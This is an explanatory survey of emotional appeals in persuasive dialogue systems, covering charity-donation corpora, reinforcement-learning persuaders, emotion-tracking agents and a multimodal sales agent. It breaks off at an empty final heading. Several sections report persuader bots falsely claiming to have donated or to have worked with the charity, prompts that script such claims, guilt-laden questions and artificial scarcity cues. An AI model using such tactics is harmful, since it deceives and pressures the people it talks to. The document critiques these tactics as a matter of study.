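# Emotional Appeals in Persuasive Dialogue Systems: How They Work and Where Their Ethical Limits Lie

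## What is an emotional appeal, and what is a persuasive dialogue system?

A persuasive dialogue system is a program that converses with a person to change that person's beliefs or behaviour. Researchers have built such programs for legal argument, car sales and tutoring, and later worked on ones that ask for charitable donations or encourage healthier habits. Most recent ones run on a large language model (LLM), a model that learns from a great deal of text how to continue a passage. LLMs also power general chatbots such as ChatGPT. Researchers call the party trying to change the other's beliefs or behaviour the persuader, and the other party the persuadee.

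*Domain Modelling in Computational Persuasion for Behaviour Change in Healthcare* (Chalaguine, Hadoux and colleagues, 2018) describes persuasion as one party trying to induce another to believe or do something. This covers a doctor who wants a patient to drink less as well as a salesman. Negotiators look for terms that both sides can accept, whereas a persuader wants a particular person to accept a belief or course of action. In practice the two overlap a good deal, and some techniques in persuasive systems come from work on bargaining.

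Unlike a poster or a fundraising letter, which makes one fixed case to everybody, a persuasive dialogue system can ask what the persuadee believes and wants, pick an argument to suit, and answer objections. Chalaguine and colleagues define an automated persuasion system as a program that asks questions, makes claims, offers arguments and handles counterarguments, under rules that fix which moves each side may make at each step. The two sides can have different moves. In one of their interfaces, the program argues in sentences and the user replies from a menu. Newer systems try to track what the persuadee thinks as the conversation goes on. For the agent in *Think Thrice Before You Speak* (2026), annotators recorded at every turn, in short statements, what the persuadee believed about the proposal, and whether the persuadee was leaning towards rejecting it, hesitating or accepting. Extra turns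 seem to help the persuader. In *Must Read*, a survey of computational persuasion, Bozdag, Mehri and colleagues (2025) cite work in which an LLM persuaded more effectively with four turns than with one.

### Arousing a feeling, showing one, detecting one

Emotion can enter such a conversation in several ways, and people tend to use the word "emotional" for all of them.

An emotional appeal is a message meant to persuade someone by arousing a feeling in them, such as guilt, fear, pity or hope. An appeal is manipulative if it wrongs the person by misusing or evading their reasoning, which arousing a feeling does not necessarily do.

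An emotional expression is any use of words, voice or gestures that presents the system itself as having a feeling, whether or not it has one. A chatbot that writes "I'm so happy for you" is expressing emotion, and the message may or may not be meant to make the user feel something. *The Future of Cognitive Strategy-enhanced Persuasive Dialogue Agents* (Chen, Guo and colleagues, 2024) lists strategies for eliciting anger and guilt separately from those for expressing empathy and disgust.

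The two can also have opposite effects, as *The Persuasive Power of Emotions* (Van Kleef, van den Berg and Heerdink, 2015) showed in an experiment on 43 students. The students read about a plan to drop bobsleighing from the Olympics, together with someone's happy or sad reaction to the plan, and then said what they thought of bobsleighing. Those who read the sad reaction liked the sport more, the opposite of what would be expected if they had simply caught the other person's mood. They apparently took the sadness as a sign that the sport was probably worth having. The sample was small, but four further experiments, some with faces, film clips or emoticons in place of written words, supported the same interpretation. The people in these studies were reacting to other people, though, and a persuadee who doubts that a program cares about anything has less reason to draw the same inference.

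In emotion-aware persuasion, the system estimates the persuadee's emotion and chooses its next move accordingly. Kajare, Priya and colleagues (2026), in *PRISMA*, apply this to negotiation, including job interviews. Before each reply, their system identifies the user's emotion from a list of twelve categories, works out what triggered it, and considers how to reframe the situation. It then selects one of twelve strategies, such as active listening or positive framing, and writes its answer. In their example, a job candidate confidently asks for a high salary. The system traces the confidence to a wish for recognition and leadership, and makes a counteroffer that stresses promotion and growth. The system uses the candidate's emotion to choose its words, but the reply doesn't have to frighten or sadden anyone. A system could also detect anger and respond with a dry list of facts.

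### The PersuasionForGood conversations

Much of what researchers know about appeals in dialogue comes from PersuasionForGood, a collection of 1,017 conversations between humans. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2019), in *Persuasion for Good*, gathered it as groundwork for a system that would adapt to each person it tried to persuade. Researchers still use the collection. For example, Nozue, Nakano and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing Persuasive Dialogue Agents by Synthesizing Cross-Disciplinary Communication Strategies*, tested their own agents on it.

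The participants were workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. They filled in questionnaires about their personality, moral values and decision-making style, and Wang and colleagues then randomly assigned them to be persuaders or persuadees. The persuader had to convince the other worker to donate part of their pay for the task to the charity Save the Children, and could also donate. Persuaders received tips on strategy with sample sentences, while persuadees knew only that the conversation would be about a charity. Each person had to take at least ten turns, and afterwards both privately entered the amount they wished to donate. A little over half of the persuadees, 545, donated something.

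Four research assistants then went through 300 of the dialogues sentence by sentence and labelled the persuader's strategies, choosing from a list of ten. Seven are appeals, and the other three are questions that help the persuader get to know the persuadee.

| Strategy | What the persuader does | Sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Credibility appeal | Cites the charity's credentials and record to earn trust | 779 |
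| Donation information | Explains how the donation works | 362 |
| Logical appeal | Gives reasons and evidence | 325 |
| Emotion appeal | Tries to stir a specific emotion | 237 |
| Task-related inquiry | Asks for opinions and expectations about the task | 180 |
| Source-related inquiry | Asks whether the persuadee knows the charity | 167 |
| Personal-related inquiry | Asks about the persuadee's own experience of giving | 151 |
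| Self-modelling | Announces an intention to give, as an example to follow | 150 |
| Foot-in-the-door | Starts with a small request and builds up | 134 |
| Personal story | Tells of someone's experience as a donor or beneficiary | 91 |

Another 1,737 sentences contained no strategy. These were greetings, thanks, and requests for money, which Wang and colleagues did not count as a strategy because every conversation has to contain one.

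Wang and colleagues define an "emotion appeal" as eliciting specific emotions to influence someone, and they list four forms: telling stories to involve the persuadee, eliciting empathy, eliciting anger, and eliciting guilt. Such sentences make up about 9 percent of those with a strategy label, and credibility appeals outnumber them by more than three to one. The list omits fear, hope and pride, and the paper gives "You should feel proud of the decision you have made today" as an example of a logical appeal. When Wang and colleagues ran a program that scores the tone of words, the emotion appeals came out more negative than positive, which they attributed to persuaders describing sad facts. Findings about "emotional appeals" in this corpus are therefore largely findings about pity, anger and guilt, and are weak evidence about cheerful encouragement.

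Other researchers classify emotional appeals differently. Petrova, Sokol and State (2026), in *How Much Does Persuasion Strategy Matter?*, relabelled the whole corpus with 41 strategies and put guilt under norms and morality because, they argue, it works through a sense of obligation. An expert who reviewed 100 of their labels disagreed with 16, mostly where categories were similar, such as emotional appeals and appeals to empathy. Bozdag and colleagues conclude that the field has no unified classification scheme. When two studies report different rates of emotional appeals, the difference may therefore come from how they define the term.

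Wang and colleagues print one conversation in full. The persuader opens by asking whether the other worker is interested in children's rights, then makes credibility appeals by introducing Save the Children, giving its website address and mentioning that it works all over the world. Next, the persuader makes two emotional appeals, writing that millions of Syrian children have grown up under a daily threat of violence and that the fighting reportedly killed or injured 1,000 children in the first two months of 2018 alone. The persuadee replies that it is hard to imagine how terrible a childhood in a war zone must be.

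The persuadee had asked earlier whether this was the charity through which people used to sponsor a child. The persuader now returns to that question and explains that sponsors can choose the location, which is another appeal to credibility. When the persuadee asks whether the persuader has a connection with the charity, the persuader says no, but adds that they want to give some of their own pay, which is self-modelling. After discussing matching each other's gifts, they settle on thirty cents each. A letter could have included the Syrian figures, but its writer could not have responded to the remark about sponsorship or the question about motives.

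The annotators did not label any sentence in this conversation a "logical appeal". The closest is a remark near the end that a small sum means a lot to people in poor countries, which they labelled "foot-in-the-door". A typical logical appeal elsewhere in the paper is the claim that a donation could help many young children.

The sentence about the 1,000 children matches, word for word, one in UNICEF's press release *No end in sight to seven years of war in Syria* (March 2018). It is therefore a reported fact with a checkable source, and it bears directly on whether the cause merits money. It is also an emotional appeal and, judging by the reply, a successful one. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a sentence may belong to several categories at once, but they had their automatic classifier predict only the most salient one to keep it simple. The classifier sometimes confused the two kinds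 of appeal when a reason was expressed in emotional words. We can therefore learn little from a count of emotional appeals, in this corpus or any other with similar labels, about how often persuaders abandoned facts and reasons.

### Pathos and the two routes to persuasion

Aristotle distinguished three means of persuasion: logos, the argument itself; ethos, the speaker's credibility; and pathos, the audience's emotions. A speaker can use all three in the same sentence. The Syrian sentence gives evidence and arouses pity, and it would also have had some authority if the persuader had mentioned that the number came from UNICEF.

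The theory that modern researchers cite most often in this area is the elaboration likelihood model, which Richard Petty and John Cacioppo set out in 1986. Unlike Aristotle's scheme, which sorts the means a speaker uses, it starts from how the listener thinks. "Elaboration" is how much a person thinks about the content of a message, and it depends on whether the person is motivated and able to do so. People who think a lot about a message take the central route, weighing the arguments and forming an attitude from their own thoughts. People who think little about it take the peripheral route and let a simple cue decide, such as their mood or how much they like the speaker. Attitudes formed by thinking hard tend to last longer and influence behavior more.

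Petty and Briñol (2015), in *Emotion and persuasion*, argue that emotion can matter at every level of thinking, but works differently at different levels. On this view, the two schemes do not line up neatly, with reasons on the central route and feelings on the peripheral one, though Van Kleef and colleagues remark that researchers in this tradition commonly treat emotion as a peripheral cue.

When people aren't thinking much, a feeling acts as a cue, and only its pleasantness matters. In their example, a bank's lobby makes a customer queasy. If asked on the spot for an opinion of the bank, a customer who isn't thinking much may give a poor one. A customer with time to reflect can dismiss the queasiness as irrelevant and remember the interest rate.

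When people think carefully, they can treat a feeling as an argument, asking whether it is a good reason to like or dislike something. Sometimes it is, as in one experiment where sad readers rated a sad story more highly than happy readers did, presumably because a sad story ought to make people sad. Fear appeals also require some thought. According to Petty and Briñol, they tend to succeed only when people come to believe both that the threat is severe and that the recommended action will avert it.

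A feeling can also bias careful thinking without the person noticing. In a 1993 study, Petty and three colleagues placed an advertisement for a pen in either a funny or a neutral television programme. Some viewers had a reason to study the advertisement because they expected to choose a pen as a gift afterwards, while others expected to choose coffee. Both groups liked the pen better after the funny programme. Among viewers with a reason to think, the good mood worked by producing more favourable thoughts about the pen. Among the rest, it raised their opinion directly without changing their thoughts. The two processes could not be told apart from the final ratings, so it is hard to show from outcomes alone that an emotional message bypassed someone's reasoning.

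Petty and Briñol add two further roles for emotion. It may determine how hard a person thinks about a message when nothing else has. Sad people often examine a message more closely than happy people, although an uplifting message can reverse this pattern, and anger has increased scrutiny in some experiments and reduced it in others. Emotion can also change how much people trust the thoughts they have already had.

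This suggests that the Syrian figures should work badly on a persuadee who is barely paying attention, because the feeling they arouse is unpleasant and may make the request less appealing. The figures should work better on someone who is thinking, who can take the distress as a sign of how bad things are and then ask whether thirty cents would help. This is an extrapolation, because in the pen study and many others like it, the mood came from something unrelated to the message, and participants read or watched one message and could not reply. But the work on emotional expression is consistent with it. When Van Kleef and colleagues gave participants a second task to occupy their minds, the other person's displayed emotion affected them less, whereas a purely peripheral cue should have affected them more.

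An appeal may also arouse a feeling that the persuader did not intend. Reactance, a term from psychologist Jack Brehm's 1966 work, is the resistance or anger people feel when they think someone is threatening their freedom to choose. In one sample emotion appeal from *Persuasion for Good*, the persuader says that the violence in Syria "should make you mad and want to help", but a reader could easily get mad at the persuader instead. Petrova and colleagues use reactance to explain why persuadees donated less often in conversations with guilt-inducing lines. Their example is "Kids are dying from hunger every minute. Don't you want to help stop that?" The opening sentence is an appeal to pity that contains a factual claim. The question that follows has only one decent answer, and a persuadee who is still undecided may well resent being asked it.

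## How do persuasive systems express emotion and respond to the listener's?

A persuader using emotion must decide which feeling to show or arouse, find words for it, and notice how the other person reacts. Engineers have mostly worked on these tasks separately. Early systems used explicit reasoning to predict whether an emotional argument would work better than a factual one. Later systems learned from human conversations how a warm persuader writes, and current LLMs can write that way when asked. To detect the user's emotions, researchers first built systems that roughly estimated whether a reply was positive or negative. Some newer systems keep a running record of the user's emotions and consult it before each move. Few of these systems have tried to persuade people who could lose money by agreeing, so it matters who or what judged each one a success.

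### Planning an emotional argument

Portia, which Irene Mazzotta, Fiorella de Rosis and Valeria Carofiglio described in 2007, was designed to persuade people to eat more healthily. Before making an argument, it used information about a user's personality and living habits to estimate how strong various rational and emotional strategies would be with that user, and chose the most promising. A rational argument for fruit might cite its effect on blood pressure, while an emotional one might appeal to the user's wish to be admired. Eating suited this work because feelings influence it so much, and a list of nutritional facts seemed unlikely to change many diets.

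A year earlier, the same group had proposed the theory, an account of what they called "a-rational persuasion", in *Persuasion Artifices to Promote Wellbeing* (de Rosis, Mazzotta and colleagues, 2006). They argued that emotional strategies, like non-emotional ones, require both participants to reason and plan. This is plausible. For example, someone who hopes to make a friend feel guilty about his diet has to work out whom the friend would feel guilty towards and what he would then do about it. The friend has to make the same connection, or the guilt won't change what he does. The group took examples from a collection of messages about healthy eating and proposed a formal way to represent such strategies, so that a program could eventually use them in dialogue.

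Unlike later systems, a planner like this lets its designers look up why it chose an emotional argument, because they wrote the strategies and the rules for comparing them. However, people have to write these by hand, and a program written to argue about vegetables cannot argue about charity or handle many of the things that people say in an open conversation.

### Giving the system a voice

Text limits how a system can express emotion, whereas a speaker can make the same sentence sound pleading or angry. Sara Asai and colleagues wanted to give persuasive systems that choice. For their *Emotional Speech Corpus for Persuasive Dialogue System* (2020), they took an existing collection of persuasive dialogues, gathered emotional versions of the system's replies from crowd workers, and had a voice actor record them. A robot can also use its body, and researchers have built one that urges people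 to exercise.

A system with a stock of emotional replies still has to choose which one to use. If a user says they are too tired to exercise, the system could sound sad, annoyed or encouraging. Experiments by Van Kleef and colleagues, in which a sad reaction made bobsleighing seem more worth keeping, suggest that people would draw different conclusions from each. Most later researchers have therefore tried to have systems learn the choice from examples.

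### Training a persuader to sound empathetic

Persuasive systems usually learn from PersuasionForGood, a collection of human conversations about giving to Save the Children. A common starting point is ARDM, a pair of GPT-2 language models trained to continue these conversations as people had, one for the persuader's lines and one for the persuadee's. Such a model can make emotional appeals because the human persuaders made them, but its training doesn't specifically favor them, and it tends to repeat itself.

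*Refine and Imitate* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2020) improved ARDM with reinforcement learning, in which a program scores a model's outputs and training makes those with high scores, called rewards, more likely. At each turn the model wrote several candidate replies. The reply that a human had written received the highest reward, candidates that used a persuasion strategy received a middling one, and repetitive or contradictory candidates received the lowest. Emotional appeals counted as a strategy, so the training encouraged them, but no more than appeals to the charity's reputation. One expert then spent about three hours marking acceptable replies in ten conversations, and a classifier learned from those choices which candidates to send.

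Each version of this system talked with 50 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, who could donate part of their pay for the task. The full version persuaded 61 percent to donate, with an average gift of 53 cents, compared with 50 percent and 33 cents for ARDM. Its persuasiveness rating was 2.98 out of 5, against 2.33 for ARDM. A version without reinforcement learning was rated lower than the full one, at 2.72, but raised more money, with 72 percent of users donating and an average gift of 62 cents. With 50 people per group, the difference between those two versions may well be due to chance. Even so, persuasiveness ratings look like a poor substitute for counting donations, and the later papers rely heavily on such ratings.

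One of the printed conversations shows that an emotional reply can work without any real understanding of emotion. A user says that they feel bad about not giving but have only just started working. The system answers that many people feel "that they are not good enough and are not worthy". The user replies that they have been feeling this way lately and, after one more appeal, offers fifty cents. The user also gave the system the highest score and praised it for making a connection. A reader could take the system's remark as comfort or as pressure on someone short of money, and the system had no component for telling the two apart.

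Samad, Mishra and colleagues (2022), in *Empathetic Persuasion*, made emotion part of the reward. They needed a classifier to score emotion automatically, but there were no persuasive dialogues with emotion labels to train it on. They started instead with EmpatheticDialogues, a collection of about 25,000 conversations labelled with 32 emotions, and merged similar emotions, such as "afraid" and "terrified", to leave 23. They used a classifier trained on this collection to label the lines of PersuasionForGood, and three annotators checked and corrected the labels in 385 of the dialogues. The final classifier, trained on the corrected labels, picked the right emotion out of the 23 about 58 percent of the time. That is far better than guessing, but it means the reward was often based on the wrong emotion.

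Their reward is a weighted sum of four parts. The reward in *PEPDS*, a successor from the same group, has five parts.

| What the reward measures | Weight in *Empathetic Persuasion* | Weight in *PEPDS* |
|---|---|---|
| Same emotion as the human persuader's line | 0.55 | 0.3 |
| Same persuasion strategy as the human's line | 0.25 | 0.3 |
| Same kind of politeness as the human's line | not used | 0.2 |
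| Similar wording to the human's line, counting synonyms | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Little repetition of the system's previous line | 0.1 | 0.1 |

The emotion part of the reward is based on the probabilities the classifier assigns to the 23 emotions for each reply the system writes. It equals the probability of the emotion in the human persuader's line at that point, minus twice the combined probability of all the others. Since the probabilities add up to 1, a reply with probability p of having the right emotion gets a reward of p − 2(1 − p), or 3p − 2. The reward is 0.7 at p = 0.9 and −0.5 at p = 0.5, and it is positive only when p is above 2/3.

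The target here is the emotion that a human persuader expressed, such as caring or trusting. The reward does not depend on what the persuadee feels. A model trained this way may still learn that people write caringly after a sad message, because its input includes the earlier turns. But it learns this by imitating persuaders, so it will also learn any misjudgements they made about the other person.

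Samad and colleagues chose the weights by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts human-written text, where lower is better. All the mixtures they tried had almost the same perplexity. The chosen mixture, which gave emotion a weight of 0.55, scored 11.25. One that gave emotion only 0.1 and strategy 0.7 scored 11.26, and the worst scored 11.32. The chosen weights therefore don't show that emotion matters twice as much as strategy.

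Twenty users talked with the finished system. They rated it 3.91 out of 5 for persuasiveness and 3.51 for empathy, and agreed to donate 68 percent of the time. Samad and colleagues compare the persuasiveness score with 2.33 for ARDM and 2.98 for the system in *Refine and Imitate*. Shi and colleagues had already published those same two scores, and the other shared ratings also match to the second decimal. So the new scores come from twenty people recruited by one team, and the older ones from paid online workers who were recruited by another team and gave up real earnings when they donated. The gap of almost a whole point may reflect differences between the raters as much as differences between the systems.

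*PEPDS* (Mishra, Samad and colleagues, 2022) added politeness, on the theory that a request for money threatens a person's freedom to refuse and that tactful wording softens the threat. This is close to the worry about reactance. Annotators sorted about 5,300 of the persuaders' lines into three kinds: those that make the other person feel good about themselves, those that take care not to impose, and those that only hint. Training then rewarded the model for using the same kind as the human had.

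Mishra and colleagues also added a second model that rephrases a reply before the user sees it if a classifier labels the reply unempathetic. To train this model, they needed pairs of cold and warm sentences with the same meaning. They ran empathetic lines from the human conversations through a paraphrasing program, which often flattened the tone, and kept the pairs where it did. They also translated sentences into another language and back to get several versions of each, for a total of 16,722 pairs.

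The rewriting model makes small changes. In one conversation, the user says they still have to think about donating, and the first model replies by asking whether they have ever given to charity. The rewriting model adds "That is understandable" before the question. Elsewhere, it adds "Sure" before a description of the charity. A person who wrote this way would seem attentive, which may be all that many users want from a short exchange about thirty cents, but these phrases express little empathy.

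Three experts employed by the research group rated 40 of the dialogues. The useful comparison is between the system with and without the rewriting step, because Mishra and colleagues evaluated both versions themselves, while the scores for the older systems again come from *Refine and Imitate*. Rewriting raised the empathy score from 3.91 to 4.21 and the persuasiveness score from 3.39 to 3.77. The share of conversations that ended in a donation rose from 64 to 67 percent, a difference of about one conversation in 40. The paper also reports a politeness score of 4.03 on a scale it describes as running from 1 to 3, so at least one of those numbers must be wrong.

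Imitating human persuaders brings a further problem, because some of what they said about themselves could be true of a person but is false when a program says it. In a sample conversation from *Empathetic Persuasion*, the system says that helping others has become very important to it and, when the user asks how much they can donate, answers that it is thinking of one dollar. The user is delighted that the system is donating and matches the sum. The system in *PEPDS* tells a user who asks whether the charity is legitimate that it has been "working with them for the past two years". When the user is still unsure, the system asks whether the user really cares about children, and the user says yes and later gives fifty cents.

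### Asking a language model for an emotional appeal

Most of this training is unnecessary with a current LLM, which can produce an appeal from a written instruction. *DialogXpert* (Rakib, Mehrish and colleagues, 2025) includes the instructions used for charity persuasion. The model receives a role (persuade this person to donate), a few facts about Save the Children, the conversation so far, and a sentence that names the next move. For an emotional appeal, the instruction is to highlight "the struggles of children in need". For a personal story, it is to tell a short, emotional one about a child the charity has helped. The model must also name the persuadee's emotion in one word before it replies.

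The list contains 19 moves, among them thanking the listener, asking why they hesitate, and suggesting a slightly larger gift. Changing the system's manner takes a few minutes, whereas the earlier systems needed months of annotation. A developer can ask the model to appeal to guilt instead of pity, although a commercial model may refuse some requests.

The instructions can also call for the kinds of falsehoods that the older systems picked up by accident. The prompt for the strategy that Wang and colleagues called self-modelling tells the model to say something like "I also donated", which is false because a program has no pay to give. The personal story carries a similar risk because the prompt supplies no real child to describe, so the model will presumably make one up.

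Prompting alone leaves the choice of persuasive move to the developer or to the LLM's default behavior. A good persuader changes approach when one isn't working, and to do this the system needs a way to judge how the persuadee responded to the last one.

### CFO-Net: learning from the persuadee's reaction

Peng, Hu and colleagues (2022) observed in *Do You Know My Emotion?* that the human persuaders in PersuasionForGood reused a strategy 63 percent of the time after the persuadee reacted positively to it, but only 25 percent of the time after a negative reaction. People apparently treat the other person's emotion as feedback. The figures don't show whether dropping a strategy led to a larger donation.

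Peng and colleagues built this habit into CFO-Net, a neural network that reads a conversation and names the strategy in the persuader's latest utterance. It has eleven answers to choose from, the ten strategies in the corpus and "none". It works through the conversation in this order:

1. It turns each utterance into a vector, a list of numbers that represents the content.
2. From the vectors it estimates which strategy the persuader is using. It stores the two likeliest in a "strategy pool" and puts the single likeliest in a "feedback pool".
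3. It reads the persuadee's reply and scores it as positive, neutral or negative. The three scores add up to 1, and the highest one wins.
4. It changes the weight of the strategy that the persuader has just used, raising it after a positive reply and lowering it after a negative one. A neutral reply changes nothing.
5. It multiplies the stored strategies by their weights and combines the result with its reading of the conversation to identify the strategy in the persuader's next utterance.

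Every strategy starts with a weight of 1. The size of each change is μ·exp(−(1 − y)), where y is the score of the winning emotion and μ is a constant set to 0.2 or 0.5. If μ is 0.5 and the network scores a reply as positive with y = 0.9, the change is 0.5 × exp(−0.1), or about 0.45, and the weight rises from 1 to about 1.45. If the reply is instead negative with a score of 0.6, the change is 0.5 × exp(−0.4), or about 0.34, and the weight falls from 1 to about 0.66.

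The formula changes a strategy's weight somewhat more when the network is more certain of the listener's emotion. With three possible emotions, the highest score is always at least one third, and even at that minimum the weight moves by 0.26, about half as much as it would if the network were completely sure. A few wrong guesses can therefore change the weights a good deal. For example, three replies classified as negative with a score of 0.6 would lower a strategy's weight from 1 to just below zero.

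In one example from the paper, the persuader mentions having a big family with two kids and asks whether the persuadee has one. The persuadee says yes, and that they sometimes enjoy it and sometimes don't. CFO-Net classifies this reply as negative and lowers the weight for personal questions to 0.736. The persuader then describes what Save the Children does, and the persuadee replies that it sounds like an important service, which raises the weight for logical appeals to 1.215. In the third turn, the persuader says that many children are starving and need help. The network correctly classifies this as an emotional appeal, but without the weights it would have classified it as another personal question.

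The example also shows a weakness in judging a strategy by the persuadee's emotion. The persuadee had mixed feelings about family life and may not have minded the question at all. The confusion could be worse with emotional appeals. In the PersuasionForGood conversation about Syria, the persuadee answered two emotional appeals by saying how terrible a childhood in a war zone must be. A program that scores words by tone could well label that reply negative and mark the appeals down, even though the persuader had aroused the intended feeling and went on to get a donation. Three categories are too few to separate sadness about the children from annoyance with the persuader.

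Peng and colleagues measured success with macro-F1. An F1 score combines the share of the network's labels that are right with the share of true cases it finds. Macro-F1 averages this score over the categories, so a rare strategy counts as much as a common one. CFO-Net scored 65.41, compared with 61.74 for the same underlying language model without the emotional feedback. In a smaller version, removing the feedback component lowered the score from 62.41 to 58.35, so the component seems to be responsible for the gain. The best earlier system had reached 64.30 by other means, so the improvement over previous work is about one point.

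This is an automatic score on recorded conversations between humans. It shows that the persuadee's emotions help a program recognise which strategy a persuader is using in an existing utterance. CFO-Net was not tested in conversation, so the result is not evidence that a system following its weights would be more persuasive. It also classified emotions unreliably, with a macro-F1 of 63.91 on only three categories. Peng and colleagues suggest that a dialogue system could use the predicted strategies to guide its replies, but they leave that for later work.

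### DialogXpert: choosing the next move

DialogXpert splits the work of choosing what to say next between an LLM, which provides general knowledge of conversation, and a small neural network, which learns from experience what works in a particular task. The LLM is "frozen", meaning that training does not change it.

Before each of its turns, DialogXpert has the LLM infer an emotion from the user's last message and adds it to an ordered record. In one emotional-support example, where a patient has discovered something painful about her boyfriend and her best friend, the record lists disgust, betrayed and disoriented. The LLM then gets the conversation, this record and a list of permitted moves, and proposes the four most suitable moves. For the disoriented patient, it proposed reflecting her feelings, restating what she had said, reassuring her, and asking a question. The small network scores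 the four proposals and picks one, and the LLM writes the reply.

The network's score for a move is an estimate of all the reward still to come if the system makes that move now. After each turn, the network adds the reward it has just received to 0.999 times its best estimate for the next turn, then shifts the old estimate towards that total. In the emotional-support task, a turn earns −1 if the patient feels worse, −0.5 if they feel the same, 0.5 if they feel better, and 1 if the problem is resolved. If a question leaves the patient feeling the same, but the best move after it has an estimated value of 0.9, the total is −0.5 + 0.899, or about 0.4. The network therefore learns that the question was worth asking even though it brought no immediate relief. CFO-Net's rule cannot account for such later benefits, because it uses only the reaction to the last strategy.

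The network needs thousands of turns of practice for this to work. Rakib and colleagues ran 1,000 simulated conversations in which LLMs played both sides and another LLM, the critic, judged the results. In the charity task, the critic classified the persuadee as refusing, neutral, leaning towards giving, or having decided to donate. The researchers used the same underlying model for all three roles to save memory.

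According to the critic, DialogXpert got a donation in 91 percent of the charity conversations, in an average of 3.3 turns. The strongest competing system succeeded in 80 percent, with an average of 5.6 turns, and an LLM with no help in choosing its moves succeeded in 47 percent. The donations were simulated, with an LLM playing the persuadee. Its prompt said only that someone was trying to convince it to donate to Save the Children and that it should answer in one short sentence. The persuadee had no budget or doubts about the charity unless the LLM invented them. Besides the general weakness of simulated users, a network trained against a single model may learn whatever gets that model to agree most easily.

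Rakib and colleagues tested whether tracking emotion helped by removing it and rerunning three of their other tasks. In price negotiations, where the system plays the buyer, success fell from 97 to 91 percent and the deals got worse. In emotional support, success fell from 99 to 96 percent, and tutoring results also got worse. They report no such test for the charity task, so it is unknown how much emotion tracking contributed to the 91 percent result there. The critic also had access to the record of the user's emotions, which might have biased its judgements in favor of a system that used the same record.

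Four human raters with a background in computing compared some replies, but only from the support and tutoring tasks. On 20 support dialogues, they preferred DialogXpert overall 51 percent of the time and a rival system 41 percent of the time. On tutoring, the figures were 40 and 38 percent. These margins are much narrower than the simulations suggested, and both tasks involve helping people who want help. The prompts seem to blur the distinction between helping such people and persuading others. In the charity task, the LLM that proposes moves is told to choose ones that are "persuasive, emotionally appropriate, and therapeutic", but someone who took part to earn two dollars did not come for therapy and may be better off ending the conversation.

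### AffectMind: reading faces and voices to make a sale

*Affective Multimodal Agents with Proactive Knowledge Grounding for Emotionally Aligned Marketing Dialogue* (Yu, Han and colleagues, 2025) applies emotion-aware persuasion to shopping. Its system, AffectMind, processes the customer's words, facial expressions and tone of voice. Separate networks turn each into numbers, and a further layer learns how much weight to give each at a given moment. A frown or a flat voice may help the system interpret a polite but ambiguous reply such as "I'll think about it."

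AffectMind uses this information in three components. One updates two sets of notes during the conversation, one on facts about the product and the other on the customer's preferences and mood. Another component estimates the customer's emotion and intention to buy. It also represents how the two interact, since an excited customer who is about to pay needs a different reply from one who is only browsing. It then uses these estimates to assign a probability to each available strategy. The paper's examples are logical appeals, emotional appeals, social proof (pointing to what other customers do or think) and creating urgency.

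AffectMind's third component is trained with reinforcement learning over whole conversations. Its reward is a weighted sum of the customer's immediate emotional response, their continued engagement, and whether they buy. The system is therefore rewarded for getting an emotional response or keeping the customer talking, even when there is no sale. A positive reaction is one of AffectMind's goals, whereas CFO-Net uses it as a clue about strategy.

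Yu and colleagues trained and tested the system on two of their own datasets. The larger contains video and audio of 10,000 sessions between volunteers and human sales representatives. The other contains 5,000 promotional conversations, weighted towards emotionally charged situations such as limited-time offers. Customers bought something within a week in 34 percent of cases in the first set and 29 percent in the second.

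The paper's main result is a 19 percent improvement in persuasive success over the weakest of six alternatives, a version of GPT-3.5 that scored 64.1 percent to AffectMind's 76.3 percent. The improvement over the strongest alternative, a system with hand-written persuasion rules that scored 71.2 percent, is about 7 percent. Similarly, the reported 26 percent gain in emotional consistency, an automatic measure of how well predicted emotions match actual ones, falls to 15 percent when compared with the strongest alternative.

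It is also unclear how AffectMind's successes were counted. Yu and colleagues define a success as a conversation that ends in a purchase, but they describe no trial with live customers, and a recorded customer cannot change their mind in response to a new reply. The 76.3 percent success rate is therefore weak evidence of how the system would perform in a real shop. People did rate the quality of its replies, giving them 4.2 out of 5, against 3.7 for the best alternative.

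Yu and colleagues also tested the system with parts removed. These results are more informative about emotion, though the same reservation about what the scores mean applies. Persuasive success fell to 69.4 percent without the component that estimates emotion and intention. It fell only to 72.1 percent without the component that tracks product facts and mood, although Yu and colleagues write in the text that this removal harmed persuasion most. With text as the only input, it fell to 65.8 percent, lower than all but one of the alternatives. If these numbers are reliable, most of AffectMind's advantage comes from analyzing how the customer looks and sounds, which is the part that laws on emotion recognition are most likely to restrict.

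According to the paper, when a customer objects or worries about the price, the system moves from technical details to other buyers' reviews, then to delivery and returns, and finally to "scarcity cues", hints that the product may soon be gone. The earlier steps give the customer information that could bear on the decision. The last adds pressure, and it is informative only if the product really is running out. Yu and colleagues write that they built in constraints against deception and against exploiting vulnerable emotional states, but no term in the reward represents these constraints. The reward also doesn't measure whether the customer needed the product or could afford it, though a customer who hesitates over the price may have good reason to.

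## How often do chatbots use emotional appeals, and how is this measured?

DialogXpert and AffectMind make emotional appeals because their developers listed such appeals among the available strategies. But most people who talk to an LLM use a general chatbot, often only for advice or an explanation. Whether such a chatbot uses a lot of emotion depends on what it is compared with. The obvious comparison is with people, who tend to become more emotional when they want to persuade.

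### The human baseline

In *Persuasion, Emotion, and Language*, Rocklage, Rucker and Nordgren (2018) asked 1,285 people to write a five-star review of one of 20 products. Some had to persuade readers to buy it, while others only had to describe its good points. The researchers scored the adjectives with the Evaluative Lexicon, a list of words that volunteers had rated for positivity and emotion. "Wonderful" and "perfect" are about equally positive, but "wonderful" scores 6.98 out of 9 for emotion and "perfect" only 4.72. Reviews meant to persuade averaged 5.48 for emotion and the others 5.38, a difference too small to notice in a single review.

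The gap was larger when the writers had money at stake. In a second experiment, some participants expected a dollar for every later participant who chose the novel they described. Their words averaged 5.06, compared with 4.71 for people with no incentive. Having to remember an eight-digit number while writing made no clear difference, which suggests that people don't plan the shift. The shift also appeared when people tried to put others off a book.

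In the fourth experiment, 781 people described a restaurant. Some were trying to persuade "The Society for Applied Rationality and Mathematics", a supposed group of scientists, mathematicians and economic analysts. People in a pretest had predicted that rational appeals would work better on this group. The writers still used more emotional words for it (4.18) than people who were only describing a restaurant (3.97), and about as many as for an audience they knew nothing about (4.17). The Association for Psychological Science's *People Use Emotion to Persuade, Even When It Could Backfire* takes its title from this result. The experiment measured only the writers' words, so it doesn't show whether the emotional appeals backfired with readers.

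### What chatbots do when nobody asks them to persuade

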